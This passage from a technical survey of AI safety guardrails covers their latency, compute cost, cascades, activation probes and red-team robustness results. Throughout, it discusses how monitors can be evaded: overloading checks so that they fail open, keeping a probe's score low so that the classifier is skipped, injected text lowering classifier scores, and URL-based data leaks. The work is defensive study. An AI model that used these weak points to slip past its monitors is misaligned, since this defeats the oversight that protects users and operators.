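ARBITER's written analysis doesn't always match its final label. Two people examined 200 of the analyses, half of them for harmful prompts, and found that the conclusion differed from the label in about 15% of cases. Reviewers who relied on the text alone would misunderstand those decisions.

### Reasoning without writing

Some recent guards are designed to keep the benefit of reasoning without the computation needed to write it out. They use latent reasoning, in which the model passes internal vectors from one step to the next without turning them into words. A few of these steps can replace a long written analysis.

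*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) tests this with CoLaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter guard that takes six such steps. CoLaGuard needed 342 milliseconds per query, while GuardReasoner, which is the same size, needed 4,408. The experimenters also cut CoLaGuard's process short. With no latent steps, it took 236 milliseconds and had an average F1 score of 80.9. Using all six steps added 106 milliseconds and raised the score to 83.8.

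Even with no latent steps, CoLaGuard scored 5.4 points higher than Llama Guard 3 8B. The paper attributes this to training on examples that include reasoning. If that is correct, much of the benefit of reasoning comes from training, which happens once, rather than from extra computation on each request. But the two guards probably differ in other parts of their training too. Also, the developers trained CoLaGuard to use six latent steps, so a guard trained to work without them may score higher than CoLaGuard does with none.

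LR-Guard applies the same idea to ARBITER. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that LR-Guard was 133 times as fast as ARBITER when it handled one prompt at a time and returned only a verdict. With 50 prompts at a time, the speedup fell to 23 times. LR-Guard can also reconstruct a written analysis when a reviewer wants one. It was still 3.5 to 4.6 times as fast when it did this, and an operator could limit the extra work to the few cases that somebody will read.

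### When a check does not finish

An attacker's text can also affect how much computation a check uses. *From Shield to Target* (June 2026) reports that attackers can overload guardrails for AI agents through the content those guardrails inspect. Operators can protect themselves by setting a computation limit for each check in advance.

A token cap limits how much the guardrail may read or write. Without a cap on writing, the operator can't tell how much capacity the worst case would require. If a guardrail usually writes 100 tokens and has a cap of 400, the operator can plan for a worst case of about four times the usual writing capacity. A low cap may do little harm to detection, since Sreedhar and colleagues found that longer analyses brought limited benefit. A cap on reading is harder to set, because the operator must either reject long texts or leave part of them unchecked.

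A time limit stops the check after a fixed number of seconds. This limits how long the user waits, but it controls computation less precisely, because a short check can exceed the limit when the server is busy. If one user's requests overload the guardrail, other users' harmless requests will also start to time out. Separate quotas for each user reduce this problem.

Either kind of limit can stop a reasoning guardrail before it gives a verdict, because the verdict comes last. The operator can then block the request (failing closed), allow it (failing open), or get a verdict with less computation. ARBITER takes the last approach by moving on to the next part of the analysis when one part reaches its limit, and at the end it accepts only "safe" or "unsafe" as the verdict. A guardrail that can also work without reasoning, like some that Sreedhar and colleagues trained, could return a quick verdict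 instead.

How a system handles unfinished checks matters most if attackers can cause them. Suppose a guardrail misses 10% of attacks when it finishes, and an attacker prevents it from finishing half the time. If the system fails open, 55% of the attacks get past the guardrail. If it fails closed, only 5% do, but the system also blocks every harmless request whose check runs out of time. If a quicker check that misses 15% of attacks decides the unfinished cases, 12.5% get through, and most harmless requests still receive an answer. The quicker check needs its own capacity, because it would otherwise wait for the same overloaded chips.

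## How much waiting time a guardrail adds

The delay a guardrail adds depends on when it runs as well as how much it computes. A guard that runs at the same time as the protected model may add no delay. Even a small guard can make a chat assistant feel slow if users have to wait for its verdict before seeing any text.

Wang and colleagues define extra delay as the difference between two average response times:

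extra delay = response time with the guardrail − response time without it

When a service shows the answer as the model writes it, the delay can be measured until the first word appears or until the answer is complete.

### Four arrangements

Suppose the protected model reads a prompt in 0.5 seconds and then writes 40 tokens per second for 10 seconds. Without a guardrail, the user sees the first word after about 0.5 seconds and the last of the 400 tokens after about 10.5 seconds. Suppose also that the guardrail takes 0.3 seconds to check either the prompt or the full answer, and 0.1 seconds to check a piece of the answer.

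| When the guard checks | First word | End of answer | Extra delay, first word | Extra delay, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model starts | 0.8 s | 10.8 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Alongside the model | 0.5 s | 10.5 s | 0 s | 0 s |
| After the full answer | 10.8 s | 10.8 s | 10.3 s | 0.3 s |
| After every 50 tokens | 1.85 s | 10.6 s | 1.35 s | 0.1 s |

If the guard checks the prompt before the model starts, the two times add up, so every word arrives 0.3 seconds later.

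If the guard and the model start together and the service holds back the answer until the verdict, the first word appears after the longer of the two times. This is max(0.3, 0.5) = 0.5 seconds, so the check adds no delay. A guard that takes 2 seconds would delay the first word by 1.5 seconds, but the answer would still end at 10.5 seconds because the model keeps writing in the meantime. The service can show the 60 tokens already written as soon as the verdict arrives. However, the operator also pays for the model's work on requests that the guard then blocks.

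Checking the full answer before showing it adds only 0.3 seconds to the total time, but the user sees nothing for 10.8 seconds. That wait matters little to a program that needs the complete answer anyway.

With checks on pieces, the user waits for the model to write the first 50 tokens, which takes 1.25 seconds, and for the guard to check them. After that, the guard checks each piece while the model writes the next, so only the last check delays the end. This works as long as checking a piece takes less time than writing one. If each check took 1.5 seconds, the pieces would queue up. With n pieces, a checking time of c and a writing time of w, the extra delay at the end would then be

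n × c − (n − 1) × w = 8 × 1.5 − 7 × 1.25 = 3.25 seconds

Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) warn in *Protect* that chaining many checks slows applications down. Their own guardrail has a separately trained component for each of four problems: toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection. At 0.3 seconds each, four checks on one text take 1.2 seconds if they run one after another, or 0.3 seconds if there is enough hardware to run them at the same time.

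### Measured delays on inputs and outputs

Wang and colleagues timed nine defences, four of them in two versions, on NVIDIA H800 chips. On harmless prompts, most added no more than about 0.5 seconds. Prompt Guard, Llama Guard's input check and SelfDefend added almost nothing. SelfDefend has a second language model examine the request while the protected model answers it.

The paper's heatmap places each delay on a scale from the fastest defence (0%) to the slowest (100%), using harmless prompts that sound toxic.

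| Guardrail | Checking inputs | Checking outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0% | 5% |
| WildGuard | 12% | 26% |
| GuardReasoner | 82% | 100% |

Every guard was slower on outputs than on inputs. A likely reason is that these guards read the answer together with the prompt, so an output check has more to read. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to waiting for the full answer, but the user waits for that without a guardrail too, so that time cancels out in their formula. An input check can also save time by stopping the model from answering a request.

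That saving explains why some input checks had a negative extra delay in tests with attacks. If the guard takes g seconds, the model takes T seconds, and the guard blocks a share q of requests before the model starts, then

average extra delay = g − q × T

In the example, the average added wait turns negative once the guard blocks more than 0.3 / 10.5 = 2.9% of requests. A test set full of attacks exceeds that share, but ordinary traffic usually doesn't, so a delay measured on attacks is a poor estimate of what ordinary users will experience. Blocking an attack also saves less time if the protected model would have refused it in one short sentence.

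The paper is inconsistent about which version of GuardReasoner is slowest. It is the input version in the text but the output version in the heatmap. The heatmap is probably right, because the paper also finds that each guard is slower on outputs. Either way, the delay comes from the analysis GuardReasoner writes.

WildGuard took longer than Llama Guard, although both have 7 billion parameters. One reason may be that WildGuard reports whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the model refused. Memory use did not predict delay either. GradientCuff, which measures how strongly small changes to a prompt affect the protected model's tendency to refuse, needed almost no extra memory but was nearly as slow as GuardReasoner's input check.

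### A guard with a time budget

Averages can hide a few very slow checks. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports percentiles for a guardrail that Uber built for its customer-facing agents. The guardrail checks each request before the agent starts and each final answer before the user sees it, so both checks add to the waiting time. Uber wanted at least 90% of calls to the guardrail to take less than 100 milliseconds.

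On a single accelerator chip, at loads of 5 to 50 calls per second, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds. The slowest 1% took more than 77 milliseconds at the lowest load and more than 104 at the highest.

The guard is fast because each request needs little computation. It writes a single token, "allow" or "block". About 93% of its input is instructions and policy text that all requests share, and the server caches the results for that text, so the guard processes only about 140 new tokens of a 2,000-token input. To keep long texts from delaying other users' checks, the server also rejects inputs above a length limit before they reach the chip. These make up about 2.1% of production traffic.

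Pal and colleagues found that a model with fewer parameters isn't always faster. Their guard has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. In an earlier comparison, its median latency was 95 milliseconds, compared with 170 for a model that uses all of its 8 billion parameters. A 3-billion-parameter model was slightly faster, at 81 milliseconds, but it approved only 49% to 67% of harmless requests.

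The same guard had a median delay of 95 milliseconds in the model comparison and about 20 in the later load test. New serving software reduced the delay by about 30%, which would bring 95 milliseconds down only to about 67. The remaining difference probably comes from test conditions, such as input length or server load.

The load-test figures also leave out the network and the rest of the application. A 30-millisecond round trip would more than double the median. Pal and colleagues tried models hosted by OpenAI and Anthropic, but network and serving time kept them from consistently meeting the 100-millisecond target. An operator who rents a guard over the internet should therefore measure the delay from its own servers.

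Delay also rises with load, because requests start to wait for one another. In a simple model of a queue with random arrivals,

average time = time for one check / (1 − share of time the chip is busy)

If a check takes 0.1 seconds to run, the average time including the wait for the accelerator is 0.2 seconds when the accelerator is busy half the time and 1 second when it is busy 90% of the time. In Uber's test, the accelerator stayed below 65% utilisation. An operator who keeps the accelerator busier will pay less per check, but users will wait longer.

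### A guard on its own chip

Running the guard on a second chip can remove the delay, but it doesn't reduce the computation. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HE-Guardrail* with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on a prompt without being able to read it. The protected model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ran on one NVIDIA H200 chip and the guard ran on another. Three guards, including Llama Guard, added no delay because each finished its check before the protected model had finished a 200-token answer.

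This result applies to the time until the complete answer arrives. Encrypted generation is slow, so the guard has plenty of time to finish. In an ordinary chat service that streams its answers, the same arrangement could delay the first word. Min and colleagues left out guards that check the finished answer, because such a check always adds its full duration to the wait.

Running Llama Guard separately still took up about 140 gibibytes of memory on the second chip. Min and colleagues also designed a way to process both models within the same encrypted data. This needed no additional memory at a fixed capacity, but it reduced the number of requests the system could handle at once from sixteen to eight. On a busy service, that could bring the delay back by making requests wait in a queue.

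### Checking every token

*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an activation probe that checks every token before the user sees it. On a single NVIDIA A800 chip handling one request at a time, the probe added 2.33 milliseconds per token. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 1,024, it increased the total time by 12.4%, from 19.32 to 21.71 seconds.

At that rate, the 400-token answer in the example would finish about 0.9 seconds late, compared with 0.1 seconds for checks on pieces of 50 tokens. But the user would see the first word without waiting for a whole piece, which may matter more in a conversation than the later finish.

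The added time per token hardly changed when Wei and colleagues varied the prompt length from 128 to 2,048 tokens. The percentage increase depends on how fast the protected model generates text. In this test, the model took about 19 milliseconds per token. If it took 5 milliseconds, the same 2.33-millisecond delay would add 47%.

ADTGuard has about 15.6 million parameters, 0.2% as many as the 8-billion-parameter model it protects, yet it added 12% to the time. *PGuard* (2026), a paper on a similar guard from Alibaba, helps explain how this can happen. A small guard consists of many small operations, and starting each one on the chip can take longer than the operation itself. Some of its calculations have to run one after another, whereas the protected model processes the whole prompt at once. The chip may also sit idle while exchanging data with the server's main processor.

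Alibaba's developers found that reading the prompt was the main source of PGuard's overhead. They rearranged the calculations so the guard could process many prompt tokens together. They also merged eighteen small matrix multiplications into two, made data transfers run in the background, and let operators choose to compute a risk score only at intervals. If the guard scores every tenth token, it skips about 90% of the scoring, but it still reads every token so that later scores take the whole text into account.

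PGuard's developers report that, with these changes, it adds 0.82% to 2.26% to the total response time of a protected model with 122 billion parameters. This percentage is lower than ADTGuard's partly because the larger model takes longer to respond, so the same few milliseconds make up a smaller share of the total. The tests in the two papers also used different hardware and serving software, so their figures don't show which guard is faster.

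### Piece size in a streamed answer

An operator who checks a streamed answer in pieces must choose how large each piece is. The effect of piece size depends on whether the service holds each piece back until the guard has checked it, as Redpanda's gateway does, or shows the text immediately and stops the answer if the guard flags a problem.

Suppose the 400-token answer becomes harmful at token 221, and the guard needs to read 60 harmful tokens to detect the problem, so it can flag the answer only after reading token 280. Each check again takes 0.1 seconds, during which the model writes four more tokens.

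| Piece size | First word, text held back | Harmful tokens shown, text held back | First word, text shown at once | Harmful tokens shown, text shown at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.85 s | 50 | 0.5 s | 64 |
| 50 tokens | 1.85 s | 30 | 0.5 s | 84 |
| 200 tokens | 5.6 s | 0 | 0.5 s | 180 |

If the service holds back each piece of text until the guard approves it, larger pieces protect the user better. With pieces of 10 tokens, the guard has already approved tokens 221 to 270 by the time it recognises the harm. With pieces of 200 tokens, it reads tokens 201 to 400 together and blocks them all, but the user waits 5.6 seconds for the first word.

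If the service shows text immediately, smaller pieces are better. The guardrail checks token 280 as soon as it is generated if pieces are 10 tokens long, after token 300 if they are 50, and only at the end of the answer if they are 200. Wei and colleagues criticise checks at the boundaries between pieces because users may read harmful text before the guardrail checks it.

The figure of zero for large pieces depends on where the harm begins. If the answer had turned harmful at token 151, the guard would have detected the harm at token 210, after the service had shown the first 200 tokens, 50 of them harmful. On average over all starting points, a service that holds text back would show about 55 harmful tokens with 10-token pieces, 35 with 50-token pieces and 9 with 200-token pieces.

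A guard that detects harm early makes this trade-off easier. Of the unsafe answers that PGuard detected, 86.3% crossed the threshold within the first 10% of the text, which would be the first 40 tokens in the example. This figure comes from scoring every token, not every tenth token. Many of the test answers are probably harmful from the start, rather than turning harmful halfway through.

Each extra check is also another chance for a false alarm. In one of the tests by Wei and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 score of 92.4 when it judged complete answers. When it checked every 10 tokens and a single flag marked the answer as unsafe, its score fell to 85.5. Extra checks can only add flags, so the drop must come mainly from harmless answers that were flagged partway through. The score of ADTGuard, which was trained to estimate where in an answer the harm begins, fell only from 93.7 to 93.6.

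### Checks at every step of an agent's work

An agent may call the protected model and its tools many times before it finishes a task, so the delays from guardrail checks add up. Suppose a task has 20 steps of 2 seconds each. A 0.3-second check before every action adds 6 seconds to the 40-second task, or 15%. If the guard also checks every tool result, the delay doubles to 12 seconds.

Running the check alongside the action would hide most of this delay, but the verdict might come too late. If the agent sends an email in 0.2 seconds and the guard takes 0.6, the email goes out 0.4 seconds before the guard can block it. A chat service can avoid this by holding back its answer until the verdict arrives, but an agent's action takes effect outside the system.

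The delay can vary greatly between guardrails for agents. StepGuard takes about 600 milliseconds per call, runs 4.22 times in an average task and accounts for 7.24% of the task's time. TRIAD makes a step 3.7 times as long, increasing it from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds.

These figures use different baselines. StepGuard's calls add up to about 2.5 seconds per task, so the whole task takes about 35 seconds, of which the agent's own work takes about 32.4. That makes the task 7.8% longer, compared with 271% for TRIAD's step, a 35-fold difference. It has two causes:

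- Each TRIAD check takes 5.1 seconds, about 8.5 times as long as a StepGuard call.
- StepGuard runs once for every 7.7 seconds of the agent's own work, while TRIAD runs once for every 1.88 seconds, about four times as often.

Even a StepGuard call would add 32% to a 1.88-second step. Percentages for agent guardrails therefore mean little without the step length and the number of checks. A 5-second check probably involves a long written analysis or several model calls, and operators could shorten it with the methods for reducing computation.

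Tasks with more checks are also more likely to have a rare delay. If each check independently has a 1% chance of being unusually slow, a task with 20 checks has an 18% chance of at least one slow check. With only an input check and an output check, the chance is about 2%.

Uber's guardrail runs two checks, one on the user's request and one on the final answer, however many steps the agent takes. It does not inspect the actions in between, so a harmful action may already have happened by the time the guardrail blocks a bad answer. Pal and colleagues plan to check tool calls before they run. Their evaluation leaves out indirect prompt injection, because they assume an attacker who can send messages to the agent but cannot alter its tools or the documents it retrieves.

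An operator could also make the agent wait only before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message, making a payment or deleting a file. If 3 of the 20 steps are hard to undo, the agent waits 0.9 seconds in total instead of 6. For the other steps, the check can run alongside the action, and the agent receives the result only once the guard has approved it. The operator has to sort the actions carefully, because even fetching a web page can leak private data. An injected instruction can put the data into the page's address, which exposes it as soon as the agent sends the request.

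## Cheaper checking with probes and two-stage systems

Most requests to a chat assistant are plainly harmless, so a guardrail that examines them all equally closely uses most of its computation on text that needs little scrutiny. In a cascade, a first stage that uses little computation checks all traffic and sends only suspicious cases to a second stage that uses more. The escalation rate is the share of traffic sent to the second stage.

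### What a cascade costs

If the first stage costs c₁ per request, the second costs c₂ and the escalation rate is e, the average cost per request is

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade from two exchange classifiers, which judge the answer together with the prompt. The first stage is about a third the size of the second, which they fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half as much as running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.33 / 0.43, or 77%, of the total, which matches the share Anthropic reports.

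Further reductions in compute have to come mostly from the first stage, because eliminating its compute would lower the total from 0.43 to 0.10, while eliminating the second stage's would lower it only to 0.33.

The formula assumes that escalated exchanges are of average length. Long conversations take more computing to check, and a second stage that starts partway through an answer has no cached results, so it must read the whole exchange from the beginning. The escalation rate can also change, for example if an attacker floods the service with suspicious requests. Each of these uses 1.33 units instead of the average 0.43, and an operator who has bought only enough chips for the average must delay requests, block them or let them through unchecked.

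### What the first stage misses

In a cascade where only the second stage can block, an attack is caught only if both stages flag it:

P(caught) = P(first stage flags) × P(second stage flags | first stage flagged)

If the first stage flags 90 of 100 attacks and the second stage blocks 81 of those 90, the cascade catches 81%. Even a perfect second stage would raise this only to 90%, because it never receives the other 10 attacks.

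A cascade that used the small classifier Prompt Guard as its first stage, with the same threshold as in the tests by Wang and colleagues, could catch only about 40% of those jailbreaks and none of the Bengali prompts, however good its second stage was.

A cascade catches more attacks when its two stages miss the same ones, whereas overlapping errors reduce the number caught when either of two guardrails can block a request. Ideally, the first stage misses only attacks that the second would also miss. Suppose each stage alone would flag 90 of 100 attacks. If their errors are independent, the cascade catches 81. If both miss the same 10, it catches 90, as many as the second stage would alone.

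False positive rates multiply in the same way, which makes a cascade practical. If the first stage flags 10% of harmless requests and the second stage flags 0.5% of those, the system blocks only 0.05% of harmless requests. An operator can therefore set a low threshold for the first stage and accept many false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal test sets. With their classifiers, escalating 20% of traffic instead of 10% would raise compute from 0.43 to 0.53. However, a new kind of attack may score below a threshold chosen on known attacks.

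### How a probe scores each token

An activation probe is well suited to the first stage because it reuses values that the protected model has already computed. At each token, the model produces a list of numbers in every layer. The probe joins these lists into one long vector ψₜ, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the results:

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

pₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−zₜ))

Here W is the list of weights, b is a constant, and pₜ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, given the text up to token t. The score zₜ, called a logit, is on the same scale as the margin of a guard that chooses between "safe" and "unsafe". For example, if the activations are 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights are 0.6, −0.3 and 1, and the constant is −1, then the logit is 1.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 − 1 = 1 and the probability is 0.73.

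Scores for single tokens are noisy. If 15 tokens in a row score −4 and the next scores 8, the last token alone would give a probability of harm above 0.999 and stop a harmless answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trained the probe on the average logit over 16 tokens, which here is (15 × (−4) + 8) / 16 = −3.25, a probability of about 0.04. Averaging delays detection slightly. If an answer turns harmful and its tokens start to score 4 instead of −4, the average doesn't rise above zero until the ninth harmful token. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results.

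In use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average. Each new average is α times the current logit plus (1 − α) times the previous average, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The server then stores only one number between tokens, instead of the last 16 logits.

### Training a probe for unfinished answers

The training data has one label for each complete exchange, but the probe has to judge answers while the model is still writing them. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, the opening appears in the data once labelled "harmful" and once labelled "harmless". Ordinary training, which gives every position equal weight, would push the probe towards a 0.5 probability of harm throughout that harmless opening.

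To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues give each position a weight that grows with its score. If z̄ₜ is the averaged logit at position t, y is the label, and ℓ is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction, then

total loss = Σₜ wₜ × ℓ(y, z̄ₜ)

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

The setting τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. They used τ = 1.

Suppose the averaged logits at three positions are −4, −4 and 3. The weights are then about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If the exchange is harmful, the total loss is 0.06, because the probe gives the harmful part a high score and its low scores before that add almost nothing to the loss. With equal weights, the loss would be 2.7, and training would raise the scores for the harmless opening.

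If the exchange is harmless, the same three scores give a loss of 3.0, compared with 1.0 under equal weights. The method penalises a single confident false alarm heavily, which suits streaming because one flag stops the rest of the answer.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose earlier work was not in the training data. They again set every classifier's threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat. A probe that read all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did better than the small external classifier from the first cascade and almost as well as the larger one. More attacks succeeded without smoothing and weighting, and the probe also performed worse when it read fewer layers.

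The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, a weakness that the WildChat threshold didn't reveal. Those requests matter most to biologists and chemists, who make up a small part of ordinary chat traffic. As a first stage, the probe would escalate such requests rather than block them, so the second stage could still clear them.

This performance seems to improve on earlier work at Anthropic. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. A detector made by retraining the protected model's final layer outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the model's size. This detector takes more computation than a linear probe but far less than a second full model.

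### Operations per token

A probe that reads every layer performs one multiplication and one addition for each activation. With L layers and d activations per layer, it needs 2Ld operations per token. Cunningham and colleagues use the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, which they describe as having 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe on this model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for Gemma 3 4B, their example of an external classifier.

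The layer and width figures do not match the published model, which has 62 layers and a width of 5,376 according to a printout of its structure in *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025), a post on Google's developer blog. A configuration file quoted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gives the same numbers. The figure of 46 layers fits the previous generation, Gemma 2 27B, but a configuration file on Hugging Face lists that model's width as 4,608. In Ji's printout, 4,096 is the size of an intermediate result inside each layer.

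With the published figures, the probe needs 2 × 62 × 5,376, or about 667,000, operations per token, 77% more than the paper's estimate. The 8 billion for the smaller model is about right. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 3,209 million parameters plus 675 million for its vocabulary, which gives 7.8 billion operations at two per parameter. The external classifier needs about 12,000 times as many operations as the probe, not 21,000. The error doesn't affect the conclusion that a probe requires almost no arithmetic.

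A low operation count does not guarantee a fast check, as the delays measured for ADTGuard showed. ADTGuard's probe was more complicated than a weighted sum, but an operator should still measure how long a check takes.

A probe also works only with the model it was trained on. Its weights are fitted to that model's activations, so the developer has to train a new probe whenever the protected model changes. Training is quick enough that Anthropic's engineers could test many versions at once on the same freshly computed activations.

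### Combining the probe and the classifier

Cunningham and colleagues also averaged the logits of a probe and an external classifier, and fewer attacks succeeded against this combination than against either one alone. Combining two external classifiers helped much less. The likely reason is the weaker agreement between probe and classifier scores mentioned earlier, which appeared even though all three models were trained on the same kind of data.

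They chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks that they used to measure the result, which slightly favours the combinations. This probably matters little for the probe paired with the larger classifier, because equal weights worked almost as well as the best ones.

Averaging the classifier's logit with the probe's also limits what guardrail injection can achieve. Suppose the inspected text lowers the classifier's logit by 3, enough in the earlier example to turn "unsafe" into "safe". If the classifier has a weight of 0.45 and the text doesn't affect the probe, the combined logit falls by only 1.35. The attacker would have to lower the classifier's logit by about 6.7 to lower the combined logit by 3. However, text that changes the protected model's activations could lower the probe's score too. The test also did not separate injection from other attacks.

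In the same experiment, the researchers used the probe to decide which exchanges the classifier would check. On their data, this cascade was more robust than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the fraction of the classifier's compute that such a cascade needs is roughly the fraction of exchanges the probe escalates, so the classifier checked only about 1% of the traffic here.

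### Anthropic's production system

The system that Anthropic described in January 2026 combines these parts. A linear probe scores every exchange as the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, writes its answer. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues and no other model reads it. If the score crosses the threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

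z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the combined logit is 1.3, a probability of 0.79. A high probe score can therefore outweigh a classifier score on the "harmless" side.

The probe's weight is 0.55, but its influence is greater than that because a low probe score ends the check before the classifier runs. An attack that keeps the probe's score low therefore avoids the classifier entirely.

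From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment, meaning that it recorded its decisions without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore flagged about 1 in 110 of the exchanges it received.

The table compares this system with its three predecessors. Computing cost is relative to the oldest design, which had separate input and output classifiers.

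| System | Relative computing cost | Flagged share of real traffic | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

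The compute formula explains most of the drop from 27.8% to 3.5%. If the first cascade uses 0.43 times as much compute as its second stage would alone, that stage would use 27.8 / 0.43, or about 64%, on the table's scale. With a probe that uses almost no compute and an escalation rate of 5.5%, the total is 0.055 × 64 ≈ 3.5%, which matches the published figure.

Another number in the paper fits less well. Cunningham and colleagues say the newer second-stage classifier alone cut the exchange classifier's compute to a third, which would be 50% on the table's scale. The first cascade would then use about 22%, not 27.8%. Rounding or longer escalated exchanges may explain part of the difference.

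Anthropic also says that the production system adds "roughly 1%" to the protected model's compute. This is consistent with the 3.5% figure, which is a share of the original guardrail's compute. The original guardrail added 23.7% to the protected model's compute, and 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%.

This match is only approximate because the 23.7% is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 1% is for Claude Opus 4 traffic, and the production system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5. If Sonnet 4.5 uses a third as much computation per token as Opus 4, the same guardrail would add about 3%.

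### How strong the robustness evidence is

Human testers made about 198,000 attempts to break the production system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no attack that worked on all eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues say this system was the most robust of those they evaluated.

The measured rate is the lowest of the four, but it is based on a single vulnerability. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate, one in 198,000 attempts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the old system's rate of 0.0187. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and the 14 vulnerabilities fell at random in proportion to the number of attempts, the production system would have had one or none about 15% of the time.

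The comparison with the first cascade is even less conclusive. At that system's rate, testers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, so finding one is unremarkable. A test three times as long that found three vulnerabilities would have given an interval of about 0.001 to 0.015 per thousand attempts, which excludes the oldest system's rate but not the first cascade's.

The evidence is better for the three newer designs taken together. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts against them, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the separate classifiers. If all the systems were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large in favour of the newer designs would occur by chance between 4% and 5% of the time. Even this calculation is optimistic because it treats the attempts as independent, when one tester may send thousands of variations on a single idea.

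The tests also differed in ways that could affect the result:

- The first cascade protected Claude Opus 4 and the production system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the old system protected an earlier model.
- For both cascades, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers the old questions with their grading criteria, which may have made attacks easier to develop.
- It also raised the maximum reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Testers may have stopped pursuing attacks that would have counted as high-risk vulnerabilities without answering all eight.

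These changes make it impossible to attribute the lower rate to the guardrail alone. They could have raised or lowered the count, so they don't show that the production system is weaker than reported. Even the two cascades, which had similar test rules, protected different models.

Cunningham and colleagues also note that the vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the highest minimum time for any system. This comparison favours a system with only one discovery, because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if all of them come from the same distribution. The average time for the first cascade was 33 hours, and the testers reported these times themselves.

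Whether the production system had a universal jailbreak depends on the definition. Anthropic says testers found none, meaning none that got answers to all eight questions. But the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of the questions, and a high-risk vulnerability, which gets answers to more than five of the eight, seems to meet that definition. Outside the reward programme, experts found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The test of the production system was too limited to rule out that similar effort would succeed there.

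The production system also blocked more real traffic than the first cascade. It flagged 0.050% of requests, or 500 per million, compared with 0.036%, or 360 per million. If the production system is more robust, some of the gain may come from this stricter setting. Anthropic describes the 0.050% as an 87% drop from the 0.38% that its original system refused. The drop from the 0.073% for the separate classifiers in the table is about a third.

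The saving in computation is much better supported than the gain in robustness. It follows from the escalation rate over a month of traffic, and the formula for computation gives the same result. The saving would still matter if the vulnerability counts were wrong by any plausible amount, because a system that is only as robust as its predecessor but uses an eighth of the computation is still an improvement.

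Using two stages adds a risk of software faults, such as an escalated exchange never reaching the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found during development that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could act as jailbreaks, so they recommend testing the system end to end.

### Other ways to route traffic

Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's first stage as a fast classifier that checks whether content concerns a high-risk topic such as biology. The system sends only matching content to a second model, which uses more computation to judge whether it is dangerous. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempted misuse instead. A topic is probably easier to recognise than harmful intent, but a topic filter also sends harmless requests, such as a student's biology homework, to the second stage. The computation required therefore depends on how common the topic is among users, and the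 filter can still miss a request whose subject is disguised.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a cascade from Google DeepMind that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe first scores each prompt using the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade allows prompts with low scores, blocks those with high scores, and sends only the uncertain ones in between to a Gemini model acting as an LLM judge.

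Blocking the highest scores immediately saves little computation, because attacks are rare in ordinary traffic. It also means that no second model can correct a confident mistake by the probe. The advantage is in detection. A prompt that the probe is sure about stays blocked even if the judge would have missed it or followed instructions in its text. With thresholds t₀ and t₁,

P(caught) = P(score ≥ t₁) + P(t₀ < score < t₁) × P(judge flags | t₀ < score < t₁)

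Attacks that score below t₀ still get through without a second check.

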